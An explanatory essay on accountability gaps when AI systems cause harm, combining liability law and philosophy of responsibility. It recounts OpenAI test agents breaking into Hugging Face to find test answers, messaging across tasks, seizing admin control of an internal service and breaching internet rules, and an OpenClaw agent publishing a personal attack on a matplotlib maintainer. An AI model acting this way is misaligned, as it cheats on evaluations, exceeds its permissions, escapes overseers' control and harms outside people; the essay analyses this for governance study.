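# Accountability gaps when AI developers cause harm

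## What it means to answer for harm

An accountability gap exists when a serious harm occurs and no person or organisation bears consequences in proportion to it. Such gaps can follow an oil spill or a bank failure as well as a software fault. They have become a particular concern in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because a handful of companies now build systems that can work for hours or days with little human direction. These systems, called AI agents, are trained models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that they can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked them to do. When an agent damages a business or injures a person, people want to know who caused the harm, who was at fault, who has to pay and who has to explain. People use the word "responsible" for all four, which can obscure the fact that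 the answer to each question may be a different person or nobody at all.

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

Suppose a delivery driver with no history of illness faints at the wheel, and the van goes through a shop window. The driver caused the damage but is not to blame for it, because the driver took all the care anyone could reasonably ask. The driver would also not be liable in most common-law countries. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to suffer punishment for it, and courts there generally excuse a driver who had no warning of a collapse. But the driver may still be accountable, which means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The police will want a statement, and the licensing authority can demand medical evidence and suspend the driver's licence until it arrives.

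A company that settles a claim out of court, admitting nothing and binding the victim to silence, has paid without giving an account to anyone. A chief executive who testifies before a parliamentary committee has given an account, but has not been accountable in any strong sense if the committee can only express its displeasure. A legal right to compensation therefore does not always close an accountability gap, and neither does a long and candid report from the company at fault.

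### The rules that decide who pays

Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence. The victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. A driver who faints at the wheel would be negligent if they had ignored a doctor's advice to stop driving, but not if they had no warning. Courts usually decide what care was reasonable by asking what a sensible person in the same position would have foreseen and what precautions that person would have taken.

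Under strict liability the amount of care makes no difference. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, lists the usual American examples, which are blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. If a tiger gets out and mauls a neighbour, its keeper pays, however good the cage was. The reason is that these activities stay dangerous even when people do them carefully. (Weil would add the development of the most advanced AI models to the list.)

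Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's. If the bakery's driver had hit the window while texting, the bakery would owe the shopkeeper the cost of the glass even if it had hired and trained the driver with care. Weil illustrates the limits of this rule with a nightclub. The club has to pay if its bouncer works the door too roughly and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival, because that was not part of his job.

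Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company, even if it owes more than it has. The law treats a company as a separate person from its owners, so a bakery's creditors can take its ovens and vans but generally not its shareholders' houses. This lets people invest in risky ventures without staking everything they own. It also means that when a company causes more damage than its assets and insurance can cover, the victims bear the rest of the loss unless the state steps in.

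These are mainly rules of civil law, in which a victim sues for money. The state can also prosecute, but criminal courts require stronger proof and, for most serious offences, a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness.

### From developer to victim

Several parties may be involved when an AI model harms someone. The developer is the company that trains the model. A cloud host, often a different company, rents out the computers that run it. A deployer, such as a bank that builds the model into its customer service, puts it to use, sometimes after training it further. The user types the request or gives the agent its task. The victim may be a customer of one of these parties, or a stranger who has no contract with any of them and learns of the model only from the damage it causes.

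Each party controls or knows something different. The developer shapes the model's general behaviour and usually knows most about its test results. The host can switch off the machines but seldom watches what the model does on them. The deployer decides which tools and permissions an agent gets, and the user knows what the task was for. A harm may require contributions from all four, each small and defensible on its own, so that no party seems responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

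Sometimes, though, one company fills nearly every role. It did so in the best-documented case so far of AI agents harming an outside business.

### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's technical report, released on August 26, is the fullest account of what happened on its side.

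OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test in a closed computing environment without direct internet access, and without some of the safeguards used in its public products, so that the results would show the models' full ability. The break-in involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a more restricted form. The other, which drove most of the activity, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and never planned to release.

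OpenAI was therefore developer, deployer and user at once. The people who maintain ExploitGym had no part in running it, according to the Hugging Face timeline quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Other parties were still involved to some extent, since OpenAI used another company's software inside the closed environment, and along the way the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

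The agents reached the internet on July 8. Many were working on problems that may have had no solution, since no OpenAI model had correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 problems before the break-in. Some of the agents looked for answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They were inside its systems from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face's investigators later recovered about 17,600 separate actions. The investigators concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' scores did not improve.

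The agents' theft was considerable, though well short of a catastrophe. OpenAI says they ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's machines, collected passwords and keys to its internal services (including the staff messaging platform), downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, including a large file from one user's account. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed five customer datasets but its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. OpenAI's repeated statement that the episode had no impact on customer data refers to OpenAI's own customers. Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists.

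### Who noticed, and who disclosed what

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack and that the company did not know which model was behind it. The company had already reported the attack to the police. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe.

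Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged odd activity inside the company's own network. On July 20, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI said so publicly on July 21. By the time anyone at OpenAI made the connection, nine days had passed since the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems.

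OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, as well as cases of internet access that the experiment's rules forbade. On June 27 staff traced a monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and made repairs. Testing resumed on July 7. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know that the agents had been exchanging messages across separate tasks. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

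Outsiders have since added to the list. In September, a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May 13, although he and others found no evidence that they got in at that time. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event. Its August report does describe an agent using one exposed credential that day to look for a file, but researchers cited in the Reuters story (carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*) said the activity seemed to go further.

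Early accounts of the incident also changed. In its first statement OpenAI (2026) blamed a combination of models, "including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an even more capable pre-release model", so newspapers wrote of two rogue AIs. A week later the company clarified that the unnamed model was not an upcoming product and said that the agents had used accounts on four other services. In August, METR and Redwood Research, research organisations that OpenAI had brought in to examine the agents' behaviour, put the number of agents at about 700. OpenAI confirmed that figure in Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. The two counts are compatible because a model is a single trained system, and a developer can run hundreds of copies of it at once, each as a separate agent.

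METR and Redwood Research are the main outside check on OpenAI's account. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). For the weeks before, when somebody might have stopped the agents, the public depends largely on what OpenAI has chosen to publish and on what outsiders such as Wiedermann-Moeller have found.

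### What followed

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has left open the possibility of suing, although people often say the company decided against it. On the day OpenAI came forward, he said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* reports that on July 31 he said the company would not pursue legal action at this time, and that there ought to be some way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks. The decision may no longer be his alone, since the chipmaker Nvidia has bought Hugging Face.

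A coalition of 15 states demanded that OpenAI explain itself, and on November 16 California sued. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges, as Xinhua reported, that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, 27 of which it had made public. The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that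 every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI accepts that its agents caused the damage, but blame and liability are still in dispute. Liability is disputed in part because the law does not treat an AI agent as an employee whose wrongs its employer must pay for. On accountability, OpenAI has explained a good deal, mostly on its own terms, and California is now trying to make it explain the rest to a judge.

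In this case, either company could probably absorb the losses. A break-in at a hospital or a power grid might cause losses that no company could cover, and the victims would bear the rest. Some writers expect that in practice nobody else will be held responsible. Others think that existing law can already hold someone responsible, that developers should pay however careful they were, or that safety rules should be the main way to prevent harm.

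## The view that no one will answer

Pessimism about accountability is older than modern AI. It starts from the observation that large organisations produce outcomes that no single member chose. Scholars later applied it to software, and then to machines that learn. People who hold the view today accept that courts exist and that companies sometimes pay. They mainly argue that blame normally depends on control and foresight, and that both shrink as more people and more capable machines contribute to an outcome. Some add that a large enough disaster might leave no court to sue in, or that companies in a race gain nothing by heeding warnings.

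### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about government, where many officials contribute to each policy. Suppose a ministry approves a bridge that later collapses. One official cut the inspection budget, another accepted an optimistic engineering report, and the official who signed the approval relied on both. Each can truthfully say that the bridge would have stood if the others had done their jobs better.

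Thompson rejected two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, because he thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped cause the outcome and was voluntary. So he did not think that responsibility disappears when many people contribute to an outcome. Pessimists agree with his account of the problem but doubt that his solution achieves much.

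The weeks before the Hugging Face break-in show why they doubt it. Different people at OpenAI dealt with the warning signs in May, June and July, and the leaders who handled the last of them did not know about the first. Thompson's questions can be answered for each of these people, but each bears only a small share of the responsibility, and it is not obvious that the shares add up to responsibility for the whole harm.

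### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability because institutions were handing them so many important tasks. She described four barriers to accountability, which she and her colleagues later revisited for machine learning (Cooper, Laufer et al., 2022). One is the problem of many hands. Another is that programmers speak of bugs as a fact of life, so a company can treat a harmful error it should have caught as bad luck. The third is that people blame the computer, as when a bank clerk says "the system" turned down a loan. The fourth is that software companies claim ownership of their products but refuse liability for what the products do.

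One of the cases behind her argument was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose faulty software killed and injured patients in the 1980s. The manufacturer insisted the machine could not have given an overdose, until Fritz Hager, a physicist at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, worked out how to reproduce the fault.

The barriers have close counterparts in AI. Headlines about "rogue" agents make the agents sound like the culprits. OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified resembles the appeal to bugs, because a problem common to all labs can start to seem like no one's fault. But Nissenbaum described the barriers as a warning, and she ended with ideas for removing them.

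### Machines that keep learning

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines create a problem that better management cannot solve. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

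A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the delay. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

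Better engineering would not remove such errors entirely, because some of these systems learn by trial and error and cannot learn without making mistakes. Matthias also thought that society would not give up the machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. He concluded that it would be unjust to hold makers or operators responsible for actions they could not control, and that law and morality would need a new way to deal with the gap.

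A maker's responsibility depends largely on what it has to foresee. The lift company could not know that this executive would miss this meeting, but it could measure how often its lifts strand people. Matthias considers such statistical knowledge and dismisses it because it does not guarantee against errors. That is true, but people rarely demand a guarantee before they blame someone. A drinks company that knows one bottle in ten thousand will explode has to decide whether to sell the bottles, even though it cannot know which customer will lose an eye. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

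Today's AI models also differ from his lift in that developers do most of the training before release, on computers they control, and can test the result. A model can still surprise its developers, because its behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. OpenAI probably could not have predicted that its agents would look for test answers at Hugging Face. But in May it had seen agents use the internet when the rules forbade it, so it could have foreseen some kind of trouble, even if it could not have known who would be affected.

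*Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further, arguing that the gap Matthias described is either the problem of many hands again or a question about whether groups can be responsible for what they do.

### A release that most reviewers opposed

Groups can make decisions that most of their members oppose, even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose an AI company releases a model only if a panel of three reviewers judges it both weak (unable to do serious harm) and well contained (safeguards would stop any attempt to do so). The panel votes on each question separately.

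| | Is the model weak? | Is it well contained? | Would this reviewer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the company releases the model. A direct vote on the release would have blocked it by the same margin.

If the model then does serious harm, A is the easiest person to blame because only A wanted the release. With a third question, there may be no such person. Suppose the panel must also agree that staff could shut the model down quickly, and each reviewer says no to a different question. All three questions still pass by two to one, and the company releases a model that every reviewer would have held back. Philosophers call this pattern the discursive dilemma. In a standard example, which Da Silva (2024) describes in *Responsibility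 Gaps*, a group votes on whether to take a pay cut to fund safety measures at work, and the cut goes through even though every member opposes it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded from such cases that a group can be responsible for a decision when none of its members is. Such an outcome is called a responsibility void. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, replied that such conclusions are "too quick". In a later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation*, they hold a person responsible for an outcome under three conditions: the person must be capable of acting deliberately, have helped to cause the outcome, and have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

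Reviewer B, who thought the model was weak but badly contained, meets all three. B's "yes" decided the question about weakness, and a "no" would have stopped the release. B could have voted "no" on both questions. B is therefore partly responsible, and the same reasoning applies to A and C.

But B would have had to deny that the model was weak while believing that it was. Braham and van Hees think such strategic voting is a reasonable option. If it is not, the responsibility void returns. This is awkward for a safety panel, because a company needs its reviewers to report honestly what the tests show. Real reviewers, though, can usually do more than vote. B could have objected in writing or demanded a final vote on the release itself. Whoever wrote the rule that allows a release over the objections of most of the panel can also reasonably be asked to explain it.

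Some voids are harder to remove. Two friends arrange to meet, forget to say where, and guess differently. Neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting. Braham and van Hees also prove that no way of making group decisions can have all of the following features:

- Nobody can force any outcome they like.
- There are never any voids.
- Everyone who is responsible at all is responsible for exactly the same aspects of the result.

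Braham and van Hees would give up the last of these. In the release example, this would roughly mean that B answers for the finding that the model was weak and C for the finding that it was well contained. Dividing blame this way is untidy, and the people concerned can argue at length about whose part was worse. Braham and van Hees still prefer it to responsibility voids, which they say would let culpable managers escape blame after disasters such as the gas leak at Bhopal.

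### The *No One to Blame* study

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that some arrangements of people, companies and AI systems make accountability impossible, because nobody in them can answer for the harm.

They first searched a database for academic papers on AI or algorithms that used words such as "unaccountable", which returned 472 results. After screening these and following up citations, they analysed 15 papers. They then analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals, which they had conducted for a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen interviewees had a technical perspective, seven a legal one and seven a mix of social and technical. One researcher coded all the transcripts, and the team met regularly to settle disagreements. They listed 20 ways in which accountability fails, in nine categories, and rated in an appendix how far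 each could be fixed.

| Category | What goes wrong | Can anyone fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Responsibility spreads across teams, suppliers and chains of AI agents, or a dominant company sets its own rules | Yes, with existing measures, inside one company; otherwise only with new arrangements |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or jail an AI system | Mostly no |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are missing or unclear, or developers have never heard of them | Only with new arrangements, and not at all where no rule exists |
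| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to a decision | Partly, with existing measures |
| Moral incapacity | An AI system cannot understand blame or feel remorse | No |
| Temporal rationalization | AI works faster than people can check it, and knowledge of how it works fades as staff and systems change | Only with new arrangements |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame to users or to the AI, or hold a title without the power to intervene | Partly, with existing measures |
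| Ideological rationalization | Companies describe AI as inevitable or too complex to govern | Only with new arrangements |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come before accountability | Only with new arrangements |

Nguyen and colleagues also found that these failures reinforce one another. When several companies build a system together, each keeps some information to itself, which makes errors harder to trace and blame easier to pass on. One engineer compared this to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failed part. Only the interviews revealed that some of the people who build AI don't know that ethical guidelines and professional standards for it exist.

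The researchers tested their list on OpenClaw, open-source software for running an AI agent on one's own computer. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its blog and social media accounts made it look like a human programmer, and the person running it remained unidentified for more than a week. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The researchers found 17 of the 20 problems on their list.

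That score is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers picked OpenClaw for its unusual autonomy, and two of the 17 problems, that the agent is not a legal person and not a human being, apply to any machine. The study shows that experts describe these mechanisms and roughly how they connect, but it cannot show how often the mechanisms leave a victim with nobody to pursue. The search favoured papers about unaccountability, and the interviewees were people who work on AI, not judges, insurers or victims.

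The ratings in the appendix are also milder than the title. Only three of the 20 problems are rated impossible to fix in every form, and all three concern holding the AI system itself accountable. Where too many teams within a single company share responsibility, the researchers recommend allocating duties clearly and tracking who did what. Even where they think accountability is impossible, they accept that the law could hold people liable regardless of fault.

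### The Accountability Horizon theorem

A mathematical argument for pessimism comes from Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*. They model a group of humans and AI agents whose actions influence one another, and they set four requirements for dividing responsibility among the members:

- Nobody is responsible for an outcome on which they had no causal effect.
- Nobody's share is larger than their ability to foresee the outcome, measured as the probability of that outcome given what they did and knew.
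- At least one member has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

Each AI agent gets an autonomy score between 0 and 1, which is the product of how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The theorem applies when humans and AI agents form a loop, as when a doctor corrects a diagnostic system, the system adjusts, and the doctor responds to the new advice. To foresee where such a loop will end up, each member has to predict what the AI agents will do, but part of what those agents do is hidden from everyone else.

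Let *a* be the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in such loops, and let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member can foresee the loop's outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. The foresight requirement therefore limits each member's share to 1 − *a*, and the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). They must add up to 1, which is impossible once *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. In one of the paper's examples, a financial trading system has a score of 0.70, so each member can bear at most 0.30 of the responsibility. The three shares then total at most 0.90, which leaves at least 0.10 unassigned. More audits do not help unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

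The proof assumes, among other technical conditions, that the feedback in the loop settles to a stable result. The paper tests the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and finds no exceptions, but it points out that this checks only whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether it describes a real company.

The most obvious difficulty is that the model contains no companies, only individual humans and AI agents. The proof depends on outcomes that nobody outside the loop can affect, but a developer that trained the agents, set their permissions and could have switched them off did affect what they did.

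The foresight requirement is also much stricter than ordinary judgements of blame. Suppose a drunk driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing into a house on the way home, and crashes into one. Under this requirement the driver bears at most a thousandth of the responsibility, and nobody else can bear the rest. The four requirements therefore conflict even in a case without AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold only by assuming that the foresight of everyone who contributed adds up to at least 1.

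Accountability may not need to be divided into shares that add up to 1, either. When several wrongdoers cause a loss that nobody can divide, courts can hold each of them liable for all of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this practice as a precedent for the shared forms of accountability they think highly autonomous systems will need. They also say the impossibility "dissolves entirely" if it is enough that the group as a whole contributed to the outcome. They associate that idea with African Ubuntu ethics and Confucian thought, but company law does something similar when it treats thousands of employees as one legal person.

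The theorem probably does not cover the Hugging Face break-in either, because it excludes loops made up only of AI agents. The agents were exchanging messages with one another, and there is no sign that OpenAI's staff were responding to them step by step during the intrusion. Oddly, this means a company could escape the impossibility result by removing its staff from the loop.

### Blaming the nearest human

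Blame can also land on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

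The death of Elaine Herzberg is a frequent example. On March 18, 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. She had been looking down, and a television programme was streaming on her phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, and it criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to machines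 that usually work.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez, who was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez bore some blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber designed the job, and the only person convicted of a crime was the one with the least say over the design. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests judging a role by whether it is practically achievable, given the person's abilities and the support they receive. Its example of an unrealistic role is a driver whom a company expects to take over instantly from an autonomous vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related failure, in which someone is formally responsible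 but lacks the authority to step in.

AI developers could create crumple zones too. In the Hugging Face case, the people on call in June would be easy to blame for letting the test continue. Whether that would be fair depends on what they knew of the warnings other teams had seen and whether they had the authority to stop the test.

### From "no one is fully to blame" to "no one can be made to answer"

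These arguments make a good case that it will often be hard to find one person who deserves all the blame for what an AI system does. The pessimistic view is weakest when it concludes from this that no one can be made to answer, because accountability does not require a single culprit. A person can owe an explanation for a small contribution, and a company can owe one before anybody has worked out which employee was at fault, a question California did not wait to settle before suing OpenAI.

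Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide Matthias's responsibility gap into four, and treat having no one who is culpable as a different problem from a lack of public accountability. Pettit, writing about responsibility voids, argues that a group remains responsible even when none of its members is to blame. Porter and colleagues treat it as settled that institutions can be legally liable and AI systems cannot. Many philosophers and lawyers make the same reply in more detail.

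Pessimists can answer that holding a company to account is a poor substitute. A fine falls on the shareholders, while the managers who took the risk may lose nothing. That is a serious complaint about who bears the consequences, but it doesn't show that nobody can bear them. Pessimists can also point out that somebody has to identify the company or person behind an AI system before anyone can demand an explanation. A computer science professor whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared an AI system to a dog that bites, where the victim sues the owner and not the dog. The comparison holds as long as the victim can find the owner. The matplotlib maintainer had to wait more than a week. When Hugging Face first reported the attack on its systems, it did not know whose model had broken in.

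## The view that someone can already be held responsible

Within a week, Hugging Face had identified a company it could sue. People who reject the pessimistic view expect most cases to end that way. People built the AI system, sold it and switched it on, and courts have long experience with harm caused by several people together. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this position deflationist because its supporters think existing institutions can handle whatever uncertainty AI adds.

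### Responsibility abundance

In *AI and Responsibility*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that when AI causes harm there are usually too many responsible people rather than too few. He begins with a case from Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but most people would be appalled if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents can ask the driver what happened and what precautions he took, and that he owes them an answer.

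Kiener generalises this into a rule. People are answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. He calls this "strict moral answerability". Unlike strict liability, it lets the driver escape blame by showing that he took care.

Kiener then applies the rule to a self-driving car. Carol designed its software to speed the car up when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Both people contributed to it and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. So are any testers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives whose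 work contributed.

Kiener denies that responsibility is like a pie with a fixed number of slices, so on his view adding more people does not reduce anyone's duty to answer. Those who contributed more may have to answer first, or more fully. If he is right, the Accountability Horizon theorem fails for this kind of responsibility, since its proof requires shares that add up to 1.

Kiener's rule makes answerability depend partly on luck. In another version of the story, Dan's settings make the car speed up, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same a moment later. Kiener says that only Dan must answer for the crash, because Carol's fault never took effect. Yet anyone who wanted to prevent another crash would also want to question Carol about the fault.

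Kiener makes a good case that people cannot refuse to explain themselves just because they lacked control or foresight. The maker of Matthias's lift would owe the stranded executive an explanation, but it could be very short. For the lorry driver, Kiener suggests something like "I did my best, but I failed", adding that the failure was beyond his control. That falls short of accountability, because nobody has to judge the answer or impose consequences. Kiener replies that a fair practice of answering would leave little need for blame unless the answers show that somebody was at fault, but a business that has lost $10 million would probably want more than an explanation.

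He also admits that having so many people to hold responsible creates a dilemma. It is impractical to hold everyone answerable, and arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. One way out is for someone to volunteer to accept responsibility, since it is not unjust to hold volunteers responsible. OpenAI did something like this when it announced that its agents were behind the break-in. But a company can volunteer an explanation and still dispute what it owes. If nobody volunteers, responsibility for what autonomous agents do may become so diffuse that it has little force, a danger described in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025).

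### The company as the responsible party

Blaming the company would avoid having to find individuals to blame. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the AI accountability gap is an older problem about many hands or group responsibility. That is reassuring only if the older problem has a good solution.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer the best-known solution for groups in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and weigh the options, and controls which one it takes. A company can meet these conditions even as its staff change. An AI developer that tests a model, writes up the risks and then decides whether to release it clearly meets them. If its voting rule leads to the release of a model that every reviewer wanted to hold back, the company can change the rule.

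Courts have sometimes found it hard to hold a company responsible. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that operated it. But a manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990, because English law required proof that a person senior enough to embody the company was personally guilty. Parliament narrowed this gap in 2007 with a law that lets a jury convict an organisation because of the way its senior managers ran it.

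Civil courts attribute knowledge and intentions to companies more readily. In a paper summarised in Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, the law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford, point out that judges infer intent from conduct and assign it to corporations, which have no minds. They argue that a court could similarly treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for some legal purpose and attribute it to the developer, deployer or user, without deciding whether the agent has a mind. They offer five factors for judging when to do so, including how far the agent departed from its instructions and how persistently it pursued its goal. Courts don't have to follow these factors, but an agent that breaks into another company to cheat on a test would score highly on both.

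Holding a company responsible doesn't settle which people bear the sanction, and a company can't be imprisoned. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that corporate responsibility works because it remains tied to identifiable humans, such as directors. Where that tie is weak, the pessimists' objection that managers escape the consequences still holds.

The victim also has to find the company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "A-corp", to represent a group of AI agents. It would last as individual agents came and went, and a victim could use it to find a responsible human. This might work well for agents that sign contracts or buy things, but an agent that breaks into a system with stolen passwords probably won't identify its A-corp.

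### One loss, several wrongdoers

Once a victim has found the parties and proved them liable, a court has to decide how much each must pay. Suppose an AI agent costs a business $10 million in repairs and lost income. A court finds the small company that deployed the agent 60 percent at fault, the model's developer 30 percent and a security contractor 10 percent. The deployer is bankrupt and has nothing left.

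Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from either of the others. If the developer pays, it can usually demand a contribution from the contractor. FindLaw describes contribution as a right to recover from defendants who have paid less than their share. Courts may divide the cost equally or by fault. If they divide it by fault and spread the deployer's missing $6 million in the same proportion, the developer pays $7.5 million and the contractor $2.5 million.

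Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The victim gets $3 million from the developer and $1 million from the contractor, and bears the other $6 million. MWL Law's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws* (2018) explains that when one wrongdoer cannot pay, either the other defendants or the victim must cover that wrongdoer's share.

American states disagree about whether each defendant should be liable for the full damages or only for its own share. The American Law Institute (2000) set out several alternative systems when it restated the law on dividing liability. Texas has a hybrid, under which a defendant less than 50 percent responsible generally pays only its own share, according to ATRA's *Joint and Several Liability*. How much the victim recovers under this rule depends heavily on which defendant goes bankrupt, as the table shows (assuming every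 other defendant can pay in full).

| Who is bankrupt? | Victim's loss under joint and several liability | Victim's loss under several liability | Victim's loss under the Texas rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer (60% at fault) | Nothing | $6 million | $6 million |
| Developer (30% at fault) | Nothing | $3 million | Nothing |
| Contractor (10% at fault) | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |

In Connecticut negligence cases, each defendant is initially liable only for its own share of the damages, but if the victim cannot collect a share, the courts reallocate it among the remaining defendants (White and Williams, *Joint and Several Liability*, 2020). California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as repair bills, but generally limits each defendant's liability for pain and suffering to its own share.

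ATRA, an American group that campaigns to limit lawsuits, considers joint and several liability unfair. It gives the example of a defendant who is 5 percent responsible but has to pay everything because the other two defendants are bankrupt. That result is harsh, but several liability would leave 95 percent of the loss with the victim, who may have done nothing wrong. Harry Zavos argued for a compromise in California for cases where the victim is partly at fault. The victim and the defendants who can still pay would split the unpaid share in proportion to their fault.

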